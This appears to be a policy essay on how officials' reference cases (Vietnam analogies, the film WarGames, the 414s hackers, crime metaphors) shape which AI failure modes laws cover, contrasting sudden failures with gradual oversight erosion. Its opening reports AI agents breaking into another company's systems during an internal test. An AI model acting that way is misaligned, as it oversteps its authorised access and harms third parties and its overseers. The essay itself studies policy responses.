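# How officials' choice of reference cases shapes which AI failure modes get regulated

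## Reference cases and AI failure modes

Officials who want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually explain why with an example, such as a film, an older technology, a scandal, or a recent incident. Listeners learn from the example what kinds of problems to expect. The example may also determine which kinds of problems the eventual law covers, without anyone deciding that it should.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps with little human direction, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US Congress to require a "kill switch" on the most powerful AI systems. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), gave the break-in as a reason.

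The case made it easy to see the danger of a machine acting outside its bounds, at a known time and against a named victim. The obvious answer was that somebody should be able to turn it off. The case showed much less about an operator who can still turn the machine off but has lost, over several years, the staff, knowledge or habit of doubt needed to tell when to do so. Finding out whether this kind of omission carries over from the speech into the statute requires evidence and defined terms.

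### Sudden and gradual failures

A reference case is a real or fictional event, technology or story that an official cites to explain what could go wrong with AI or how to govern it. A landlord does something similar when pointing to a candle fire in the next building while announcing new house rules. A failure mode is a distinct way in which an AI system, or the people and institutions around it, can go wrong. In the same way, a car may crash because its brakes fail or because its driver falls asleep, and better brakes would not prevent the second kind of crash.

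A sudden failure has a date, a visible event and usually an identifiable victim, as when a pipe bursts and floods the apartment below. A gradual failure builds up through many small steps, none of which looks like an accident, as when damp spreads through a wall. The distinction is about how a failure shows itself, not how much harm it does. A single event can also involve both kinds. If the pipe burst after ten years of skipped inspections, officials could respond to the flood with a rule about pipes, a rule about inspections or both. Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, could likewise happen in an afternoon or over a decade, and legal texts define it in different ways.

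Gradual misalignment is a slow drift of what AI systems pursue, or of the institutions that rely on them, away from what people want. For example, a bookshop might adjust its recommendation software a little every month toward whatever sells, until customers who came for advice get advertising, though nobody at the shop chose that outcome. Oversight erosion is the decline of people's ability or willingness to check, understand and correct AI systems. It happens in an accounts office when clerks review every invoice the software approves, then one in ten, then only the ones that draw complaints, by which time the last person who could do the job by hand has retired. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Each lapse is brief, but many of them over time can become oversight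 erosion.

These slow failures are hard to cite partly because they are hard to record. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares how public collections of AI incidents define an incident. The AIAAIC repository defines it as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, while the AI Incident Database requires an alleged harm or near-harm event. The accounts office would struggle to qualify under either definition, since nothing happened there on any particular day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and that recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to specific harms. Officials looking for examples are therefore likely to find a set skewed toward sudden events.

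### Where a comparison can act

A reference case is a case that an official cites to explain a danger or a rule. It can serve as a metaphor, an analogy or a precedent. Strictly speaking, a metaphor implies a likeness between unlike things ("data is the new oil"), while an analogy states a likeness and draws a prediction or an explanation from it. A precedent is an earlier ruling or rule that people treat as authority for the next one.

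Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably in the survey *AI is Like…*, reasoning that people seem to process them similarly. Maas describes five stages at which a comparison can affect a technology and its regulation.

Comparisons first affect a technology during innovation. After General Motors abandoned its EV1 electric car, the description of electric vehicles as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested. In the Soviet Union of the 1950s, official philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine, and research moved away from human-like thinking machines. Comparisons then influence who studies a technology's impacts. The likeness between software code and legal text, for example, drew legal scholars into the study of code. Comparisons also help set the agenda. Campaigners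 against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained from emphasizing the injuries those weapons inflict, but this approach worked less well against "killer robots".

Once a subject is on the agenda, a comparison can frame the policy choices. Early debates on nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. If officials treat AI as a "product", product-safety law seems the natural way to regulate it. They then tend to overlook risks that arise during development, before anything is on sale, and damage to fundamental rights that does not resemble a consumer's complaint.

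The last stage is legislation and court rulings. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for what their users post. Judges who liken a chatbot to a search engine may extend part of that shield to its maker, while judges who see it as a creator of content may hold the maker responsible for its output. Even a statute that makes no comparisons has this problem, because its definitions set its scope and courts often read them by their ordinary meaning.

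Maas also collects 55 analogies for AI, including brain, black box, animal, weapon, judge and "the new electricity", and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. Some point to gradual failures. AI as a companion points to human over-trust, which is close to automation bias. AI as an "agent" points to delayed harms to society, among other things, and AI as a "usurper of human decision-making authority" points to a gradual surrender of human choice. But a weapon or a hacker brings to mind events that anyone can picture, while a gradual surrender of choice has no specific date. The collection names slow failures but offers very few cases of them.

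Much of Maas's support for the five stages consists of illustrations that other scholars have argued for, with few measured effects. Maas is open about the limits, citing an experiment on metaphors for crime in which most participants favored law-and-order measures whichever metaphor they read. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) makes the bolder claim that metaphors are so powerful that people find it difficult to discuss AI in other terms. But Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, objects that researchers define "frames" inconsistently and sometimes credit them with effects that the underlying theory does not support. The stages are best used as a list of places to look for such effects. The agenda, the framing of policy, and the drafting and reading of statutes are the most relevant stages for the content of law.

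### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied recent disasters more closely than any other kind of reference case. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 as part of a theory with three streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas not yet put to use, and the political mood. When the streams join, policy can change, but usually only for a short time. Statistics about a problem are often not enough to join them, but a crisis can be. Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events, which made the concept hard to test.

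Thomas Birkland tightened the definition of a focusing event in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his version, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will draw. A gradual failure may do a lot of harm and still not meet most of these criteria.

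The visibility of harm also seems to affect whether legislators act. *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compares the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Outrage at the spill's highly visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, led to fewer concrete results, but the politics of nuclear power were also already polarized. Because the cases differed in both visibility and polarization, the comparison cannot isolate visibility as the cause. It still gives some reason to expect that AI failures without visible damage will be less likely to lead to legislation.

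The COVID-19 pandemic complicates that expectation. DeLeo and colleagues tracked six disease outbreaks or groups of outbreaks from 1995 to 2020, counting quarterly mentions in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times*. COVID-19 coincided with a far larger rise in attention than any of the others, even though it was neither sudden by Birkland's standard nor confined to one place, and health officials knew of it before the public did. This estimate rests on about nine months of COVID-19 data, but it suggests that a slow-onset problem can dominate the agenda when the numbers rise fast enough. The eleven laws from Congress in the study paid for relief, testing and care or loosened existing programs, and none sought to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. When a slow failure does get attention, lawmakers may therefore address the damage but not its causes.

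The early version of Birkland's theory suggested that events teach policymakers about the real problems behind them. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, Birkland calls that incomplete at best. Large events become symbols, and participants give them whatever meaning suits their aims. Advocates present the event as proof that policy has failed and attach a solution they already had, often arguing that it would have prevented the harm. Events can break deadlocks, speed up existing trends, or lead to no change at all.

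### From case to clause

If reference cases do decide what the law covers, they should do so in four steps. An official cites a case, names the problem it supposedly reveals, and chooses a remedy, which a drafter then writes into a clause. In the same way, the landlord cites the candle fire, names the problem as "the danger of open flames", decides on a ban, and writes a house rule forbidding candles. No one considers the old wiring, which could also burn the building down.

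Any step in this chain can fail. Two officials may cite the same case but name different problems, as Birkland's account of symbols would predict. A committee may widen a clause to cover failures the case never involved, or write one that doesn't cover the cited case. The most damaging failure occurs when somebody drafted the remedy before the case occurred, because the remedy then cannot have come from it. The kill-switch bill raises this problem because the posted text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, 2026, three days before Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public.

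A case that occurs too late to influence a bill's contents can still help it pass. The oil spill did roughly this for legislation that had been stuck for fourteen years. A claim that a reference case "shaped" a law should therefore distinguish influence on the law's contents from influence on whether and when it passed. Evidence for the second kind of influence is much easier to find, but it doesn't show which failure modes the law covers.

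The case may also have done neither. An official who has worried about runaway machines for years will probably both cite a runaway machine and sponsor a bill against it, so the case and the clause match because both come from that worry. Earlier drafts and statements by the same official would help distinguish this from real influence, as would a comparison with officials who worked on the same subject but cited something else.

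### Crowding out and narrow drafting

Critics of vivid examples tend to conflate two complaints. One is crowding out, where one failure mode receives less total attention or regulation because another receives it instead. The other is narrow drafting, where officials write a law around the features of its reference case, so the law doesn't cover other failure modes.

A vivid case crowds out gradual failures only if it reduces the total attention they get. Suppose a legislature holds 20 hearings on AI one year and 40 the next, with 10 on gradual failures each year. Their share has halved, but nothing has crowded them out. If the number instead drops from 10 to 4, the vivid case may have crowded them out, though an election or a change of committee chair could produce the same drop. Proof would require counts of hearings, bills or enforcement staff from before and after the vivid case, and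 some reason to think that gradual failures would otherwise have received as much attention as before.

The general theory that issues compete for attention is plausible. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* summarizes research according to which citizens and political systems can prioritize only a few issues at a time, so sudden negative events push others aside. But the article notes that most studies of this competition deal with the mass media. Unlike a newspaper's front page, a statute book has no fixed size. A scare about one AI failure might also raise interest in related ones.

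The evidence for narrow drafting comes from a law's definitions, exemptions and successive drafts, and most importantly from signs that a broader version was available. Narrow drafting can occur without any crowding out. For example, a law limited to runaway agents may pass in a year when hearings on oversight erosion double.

An American privacy law shows how the test works. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 after a newspaper disclosed the video rental records of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, according to *Video Privacy Protection Act* by the privacy group EPIC. The law narrowly covers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual material", which closely matches what happened to Bork. But the drafters had also considered library records. The Congressional Record (1988) shows that the title of the bill the Senate took up included "the use of library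 materials or services". The operative section of the enacted *Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* covers video tape rental or sale records and omits libraries. Something led to their removal between the draft and the vote, so a reader who compared only the newspaper story with the final statute would overestimate how much the story explains the law's scope.

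## How analogies steer decisions: Vietnam and the experiments

A statute can match a news story for reasons that appear in neither, as the Bork case shows. To learn whether a case influenced officials, researchers need records of what the officials told each other in private, which governments tend to keep closed for decades. The US government has opened many of its records on Vietnam, so the escalation of 1965 has become a standard test of whether comparisons with the past steer policy or only help officials defend it.

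### What a comparison does for an official

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the Vietnam decisions through interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents. Khong concluded that leaders use analogies to justify policies, but also for six tasks before they decide. Analogies help them define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a course of action, then assess how likely that course is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

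The classic example is Munich, where Britain and France let Adolf Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938 in the hope of peace. A year later Europe was at war. An official who sees another Munich in a new crisis has most of a policy before learning anything about the country in question. The official concludes that the aggressor will want more, that the stakes are a world war, and that the right course is to resist now, while the aggressor is still weak. The official also concludes that resistance is moral, because it protects a victim, and that the main danger lies in giving way.

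Khong used cognitive psychology to explain why reasoning by analogy often goes wrong. People tend to pick a past case because it looks similar to the present one on the surface. They then use details from the old case to fill gaps in what they know about the new one, and they keep believing the two match after seeing contrary evidence.

### Three comparisons in 1965

By July 1965, about 75,000 American troops were in South Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to send about 100,000 more and call up 235,000 reservists. Three earlier events stood out in the debate, and each implied its own answers to Khong's six questions.

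| Task | Munich, 1938 | Korea, 1950–53 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | An aggressor testing its opponents | A Communist invasion from outside | A nationalist war against a foreign army |
| Stakes | A third world war | The spread of communism in Asia | Smaller than the cost of a long war |
| Course of action | Resist early | Send troops but limit the war | Negotiate and leave |
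| Chance of success | Good, if early | Good, since South Korea survived | Poor |
| Moral rightness | Right | Right | Doubtful, because France was a colonial power |
| Main danger | Backing down | Chinese intervention | A stalemate that the public at home will not support |

The Munich analogy ruled out withdrawal but gave little guidance on how to fight. The Korea analogy was more specific. It supported sending ground troops, because they had saved South Korea, and bombing North Vietnam gradually without invading it, because China had entered the Korean War after American forces pushed toward its border. The analogy to Dien Bien Phu, the fortress whose fall hastened the end of France's war in Indochina, supported a negotiated exit.

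*From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars*, a 2011 article in American Diplomacy, argues that officials were right to see the Korean War as directed by major Communist powers. The war in Vietnam, however, had indigenous roots. On this account, officials drew a sound lesson from Korea but applied it to a different kind of war.

### Why the French defeat failed to persuade

George Ball, the undersecretary of state, was the main dissenter. In his memo *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* (July 1, 1965), he told President Lyndon Johnson that nobody could promise victory "no matter how many hundred thousand white, foreign troops we deploy", a description that also fit the French troops who had fought there earlier.

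McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, had written a rebuttal of the French comparison the day before. *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965) compares the two cases point by point. France was a colonial power trying to restore its rule. Its governments were unstable, and its war was so unpopular that the National Assembly never allowed conscripts to serve in it. The United States had come at the request of successive governments in Saigon, and 62 percent of respondents in a Harris poll that week approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. Bundy concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous", despite superficial similarities.

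Many of these differences were real, but some of the most reassuring ones were temporary. Bundy compared a France worn down by seven years of war with an America that had barely started, a difference that escalation would shrink. He noted that neither side had yet committed its full strength. France had also lost despite superior numbers. Bundy's own figures gave the French side 470,000 men, including local forces, against 350,000 for the Communist-led Viet Minh.

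Ball tried again at the White House on July 21. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, handwritten by the presidential aide Jack Valenti, Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid open battle as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that they might, but thought constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. That afternoon Ball cited Korea to argue for leaving, showing a chart that compared American casualties there with public support for that war.

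Ball and Bundy also worried about different outcomes. Bundy thought the Americans clearly would not be "thrown out", as the French had been. Ball replied that the problem was getting "bogged down" without winning. The French case illustrated that fear poorly, because most people remembered it for a spectacular defeat.

The French comparison also did little to show what was at stake. Ball proposed letting the Saigon government fall and negotiating, which would probably lead to a Communist takeover. Johnson asked whether that would break the word of three presidents. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, saw a greater risk of a third world war if the United States stayed out, and compared its hesitation with "our indolence at Munich". Ball was mostly arguing about the odds of winning, but someone who expects retreat to lead to a world war may think even poor odds are worth taking.

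### Did the policy come first?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the analogies affected the decision. On this view, officials choose a policy for other reasons, such as containing communism or protecting themselves politically at home, and then look for a past event that makes it sound wise. If so, Johnson's advisers used Munich and Korea to justify sending troops, and the analogies don't explain why he sent them.

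Part of Khong's answer is that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. That helps, but they still had people to persuade in closed meetings. Lodge, for example, was trying to win over a president in front of colleagues.

Khong's stricter test is whether an analogy explains the choice among the available options. Containment can explain why Johnson fought, but it is also consistent with much heavier bombing or an invasion of the North. Khong argues that the memory of Korea accounts for the choice of gradual bombing and a limited ground war. This fit between analogy and policy is better evidence than a quotation, since officials who chose an analogy only for show would have no reason to match it to the details of the policy. It isn't conclusive, because China bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, so a cautious president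 might have held back without thinking about Korea.

Some of the record favors the skeptic, because officials could spot a bad analogy but looked hardest at the one that threatened the policy they preferred. The French comparison received a detailed rebuttal, while nobody questioned Lodge's remark about Munich. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* points out that even Bundy, who often criticized other people's inaccurate analogies, let the remark pass. When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, one of the two Bundy brothers in the room objected that Korea had a "status quo" and Vietnam did not. That difference should also have weakened any hope of repeating the Korean outcome, but the notes don't show anyone saying so.

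Johnson later wrote in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops* that he had been convinced retreat "would open the path" to a third world war. A memoir is a public defense and deserves less weight than notes taken at the time, but the two sources agree on how officials saw the stakes. The analogies most plausibly made withdrawal look more dangerous and a limited war more promising, rather than creating the wish to stay in Vietnam.

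Khong's stricter test also applies to legislation. If a reference case influenced the contents of an AI law, it should help explain why the drafters chose one remedy over the others available.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Ernest May, a historian at Harvard, had already argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American officials reason from history, but usually badly. They tend to seize on the first parallel that comes to mind and look no further. Analogies can also build on one another. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Harry Truman thought of the unchecked aggression of the 1930s. Fifteen years later Korea became a model for Vietnam, which then became a warning. In an occasional paper for Air University, Jeffrey Record examines how over-reliance on Munich and Vietnam has affected American policy since the Second World War.

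May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing options, officials should sort their beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. They should then list the likenesses and differences for every analogy that comes up. The lists are short and quick to make, and are meant to keep officials from settling the question with a comparison they haven't examined.

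One of the book's cases is closer to ordinary regulation than Vietnam is. In 1976 a new swine flu at an American army base reminded health officials of the 1918 pandemic. The government set out to vaccinate the whole country and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. A list of differences between 1918 and 1976 would have included antibiotics, which doctors in 1918 did not have for the pneumonia that often followed the flu. That difference would have given officials a reason to ask how much of the 1918 death toll could recur, though it alone would not have shown that the program was a mistake.

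Bundy's memo shows the limits of Neustadt and May's method. The memo was essentially a long list of differences, and it made a weak policy look well examined. The method only protects officials who apply it to the comparisons they like as well as those they want to reject.

### Experiments with irrelevant cues

Archives cannot show what Johnson would have done if nobody had mentioned Munich. In an experiment, researchers can vary the comparison and hold everything else fixed, although the participants' decisions have no real consequences.

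In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich had political science students read about an invented crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor, and recommend what the United States should do. The crisis was the same for everyone except for some trivial details. One version evoked the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". The other evoked Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after Johnson's secretary of state.

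Students who read the version with the Second World War details recommended stronger intervention, but the two groups did not differ in how similar they thought the crisis was to either war. This suggests that a past case can affect advice without the adviser consciously accepting the comparison. It also makes it harder to argue that people generally pick analogies to justify policies they already prefer, because Gilovich, not the students, chose the cues.

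### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. In the first, which Maas cites in the Institute for Law & AI survey, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the "beast" group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" group. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the text.

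The gap of 18 percentage points is an effect between small and medium in size. It equals about 0.18 on Cohen's *w*, a standard measure of effect size on which 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

Four online experiments tested how the effect worked. A single word was enough to produce it. In the "beast" group, 71 percent favored enforcement, compared with 54 percent in the "virus" group. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral text had no effect, so the words had to describe the crime problem. In another experiment, participants chose which of four subjects to investigate before advising the city. Forty percent of those who had read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read "virus". The difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the paragraph. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early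 metaphor influences how people interpret the information that follows.

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) repeated the main result with a fixed list of policies to choose from. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers tried to replicate the result in one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. They added a neutral version that called crime simply a "problem", and in the first two experiments they also measured people's preferences before the reading. The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the four experiments, and the last was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect.

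Reading about crime shifted people's preferences toward enforcement, whichever word they had read. On a scale from 0 (only reform) to 2 (only enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans.

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that the dispute depended on how one answer was classified. Both teams had counted "neighborhood watch" programs as enforcement, but people surveyed in 2014 saw them as closer to reform. After reclassifying that answer, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a gap of about 5 points in the expected direction, both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own. Under the old classification, the combined data had pointed in the opposite direction, so the effect is not robust to how researchers classify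 that one answer.

Their second new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed answer. The 521 participants chose between street patrols and education reform, and 61 percent of the "beast" group chose patrols, compared with 53 percent of the "virus" group (an effect size of 0.09). Christmann and Göhring (2016) ran a German replication with 115 students. They found the expected pattern after excluding answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally, but the difference was not significant when they analyzed the data as in the original study.

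The 2011 paper reported that the metaphor mattered more than party allegiance. The metaphor shifted responses by 18 to 22 points, while political groups differed by 8 or 9. In the 2015 experiment, party allegiance mattered more. Republicans were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols, a gap almost three times the effect of the metaphor.

### What legislators are likely to have in common with the participants

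The participants in these experiments were students and paid online volunteers, not legislators. They read one paragraph, had no colleagues to argue with and faced no consequences from the result. Legislators have staff, parties and long-held positions, all of which probably weaken the effect of a single word. The experiments therefore fall far short of showing that calling AI a "weapon" or a "tool" determines what a law contains.

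A reference case influences people more than a one-word metaphor does because it also supplies a subject, a sequence of events and often a culprit. Steen and colleagues' result for simply reading about crime may therefore be more relevant to AI policy than the dispute over the beast and virus metaphors. They mention as a possible explanation that the text described an outburst of crime, which may call for enforcement, and that a text about long-term prevention might have moved readers toward reform instead. If that is right, an official who describes AI risk through a break-in may increase support for emergency powers, while one who describes years of declining oversight may increase support for training and audits. The crime experiments did not test either prediction.

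The Vietnam record also shows that analogies can sway even experienced officials with access to expert advice. But it covers one set of decisions, which scholars chose to study partly because the analogies were so prominent. Johnson could also decide with a handful of advisers, whereas a bill goes through committees, amendments and votes, where other people can bring up other cases.

Any influence is likely to be greatest while officials are still deciding what kind of problem they have. The crime experiments offer tentative support for this, since the metaphor affected what people wanted to investigate only when it came first. Well before any rules are drafted, a committee that starts with the example of a runaway machine might likewise call more witnesses on shutdown controls and fewer on staffing or training.

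## WarGames and the first computer crime laws, 1983 to 1987

American officials had barely begun to decide what kind of problem computer break-ins were when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about one that opened on June 3, 1983. In the film, a teenager has his home computer dial one phone number after another until it reaches a computer belonging to NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a computer game and nearly sets off a nuclear war.

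The plot of *WarGames* depends on two failures. An outsider gets into a military computer, and the military has given that computer the power to launch missiles because officers hesitated during a drill. If people had kept control of the launch, the intrusion could still have caused a false alarm, but the computer could not have tried to fire the missiles itself.

Later writers often credit *WarGames* with starting both federal computer-security policy and federal hacking law, as New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) does. Documents from the time support parts of that account, but a group of real teenagers had a clearer influence on the hacking law.

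### From Camp David to a directive

The best-known account comes from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on June 4. Four days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, he put down his notes and retold the plot to cabinet secretaries and sixteen members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

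According to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), which calls the film's influence on policy direct, the question led to fifteen months of memos and meetings and then to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Reagan signed the directive, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on September 17, 1984. It made the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, responsible for securing government computers.

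People who watched *WarGames* in the same room could evidently come away worried about hackers, nuclear weapons or both. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, recalls that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. He took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. He thinks the film strengthened Reagan's existing wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons, but he denies that films changed the president's policies.

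The surviving records of the directive begin later that summer. On September 7, 1983, a CIA officer circulated an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a cover note explaining its origins. An official on the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film or the question.

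The timing fits Kaplan's account, but it also fits a routine update of an old policy. Congress's auditors had found the 1977 directive unclear about which agency was responsible for what, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984).

If the film influenced the directive's contents, it most likely did so through the addition of computers, which the CIA officer described as a significant change in scope. The rest of the policy has less in common with the plot. A later, undated White House draft dealt mainly with "hostile intelligence services", not teenagers, and made the NSA's director the "national manager" for computer security. Nothing in *WarGames* suggests that arrangement. It more likely came from Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer and, Kaplan reports, drafted the directive. Latham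 had worked at the NSA and believed that no other agency had the necessary skills.

Khong tested the Vietnam analogies by asking whether they explained the choice among the available options. *WarGames* mostly fails that test for NSDD-145. The film may well have made the president care about computer security, which would have helped officials who already had a policy in mind. But the evidence even for this rests heavily on later recollections, much like the story linking a *Mission: Impossible* film to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

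### The adviser behind the script

The film's makers had help from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Ware had been warning for years about the danger the film depicts. In 1967 he wrote a paper on the dangers of connecting computers to one another, arguing that anyone who broke into one part of a network could move through the rest. Kaplan writes that the paper annoyed the chief scientist of the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, who begged his superiors not to impose a security requirement. He compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first airplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

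Ware also sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board. In 1980 the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked him whether an outsider could reach a NORAD computer by phone. Ware told them the computer was supposed to be closed to outside lines, but some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends.

The film and the experts' warnings can therefore both help explain the directive. David Kalat notes in *Nervous System*, a column on the history of computing, that people inside the NSA had been warning of the danger for some time before Vessey asked about it. The film brought one of their worries to the attention of a president who had probably never read a paper on network security. The government was also already working on the problem. By the fall of 1983 the Pentagon's Computer Security Center had completed its criteria for judging how far to trust a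 computer system, a project too large to have started after the film opened.

But Ware also worried about insiders. When he testified to a House subcommittee that October, he said that outside the military the big threat was "people within the system themselves". Most known computer crimes were committed by someone with permission to use the machine. A legislator who learned about computer security from *WarGames* would have learned about only one of the dangers its adviser had in mind.

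### The 414s

On May 9, 1983, an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, began receiving odd messages from a user logged in as "DEMO". The user didn't know what system he was on and wanted to find the games. He was one of the 414s, a group of young computer enthusiasts named after Milwaukee's area code. Kalat reports that on June 3, the day *WarGames* opened, they got into a computer at the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where both the username and the password were "test". While trying to erase their traces, they accidentally deleted payment records and caused about $1,500 in damage. The FBI planted a *Star Trek* game on the system, waited for them to come back and traced their calls.

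Draft FBI testimony in *Computer Crime*, a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, describes an earlier case. In 1980, agents in New York identified a group of middle-school-age children who had used their school's computer to get into more than 20 others. The children had destroyed a Canadian firm's inventory and billing figures.

On September 26, 1983, a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman opened three days of hearings on computer security. Members watched a clip from *WarGames* that, according to the subcommittee's report, showed "the relative ease with which computers can be accessed". The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. He told a congressman that he first questioned the ethics of what the group was doing "once the FBI knocked at my door". He also said the group had created an account at Los Alamos so they could return, and had named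 it "Joshua" after the password in the film.

Three weeks later, in the most important exchange for the law, Glickman asked the FBI whether intentional, unauthorized access to someone else's computer was a crime in itself. The report states that concern about the Milwaukee hackers led him to ask. Floyd Clarke, a senior FBI official, replied, "Not necessarily." If the intruder did no damage and took no information, there might be no federal crime. The 414s therefore have a documented connection to a specific gap in the law. The film's documented role at the hearings was smaller, since the clip illustrated a danger that Patrick was there to describe in person.

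In New America's retelling, lawmakers watched clips of WarGames at hearings where they debated the need for hacking legislation. But the House Committee on Science and Technology states that its hearings did not focus on the pending bills, although some witnesses discussed them. The committee also had no authority over criminal law, which belongs to the Judiciary Committee. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, links the film to the law more directly in MEL Magazine's oral history, where he says that lawmakers working on the hacking provisions called the film a realistic depiction of the threat. That shows they found it useful as evidence, but not that they would have written a different law without it.

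Congress would probably have acted anyway. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and about 21 states had computer crime laws by October 1983. Reagan had watched the film, but his administration was in no hurry to legislate. In draft testimony, the FBI supported two pending bills in principle but reported no significant problems in prosecuting computer crimes under existing statutes. In November, five months after Reagan's question, a Justice Department official prepared testimony asking Congress to set computer fraud aside for further study, because legislating on it "may be premature".

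### What became a crime

In October 1984, Congress passed the first federal computer crime provisions as part of a large anti-crime package, the Comprehensive Crime Control Act. *The Computer Abuse Law of 1984* (2020), a chapter in a legal treatise, describes them as the first to specifically cover crimes in which the computer is the direct target. The provisions created three offenses, all of which required a person to have accessed a computer without authorization or used authorized access for purposes it did not cover. The person also had to obtain secret government information, obtain protected financial records, or use, change, destroy or disclose information on a government computer.

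The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 went further by making it a crime for an outsider simply to enter a computer reserved for the federal government's use, which closed part of the gap Clarke had described. It also added offenses for computer fraud, damaging certain computers and trafficking in passwords. The idea of unauthorized access is still in use, and a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on a state computer-access law.

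These statutes center on an outsider who dials in, a description that fits both *WarGames* and the 414s. Two details of the 1986 act point more toward the 414s. The password offense resembles their case more closely because they traded access codes on electronic bulletin boards, whereas the boy in the film works mostly alone. The damage offense required a loss of at least $1,000, except where the intrusion could affect someone's medical care. That exception makes sense after the 414s' break-in at a cancer hospital, and nothing in the film corresponds to it.

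### Insiders and unchanged passwords

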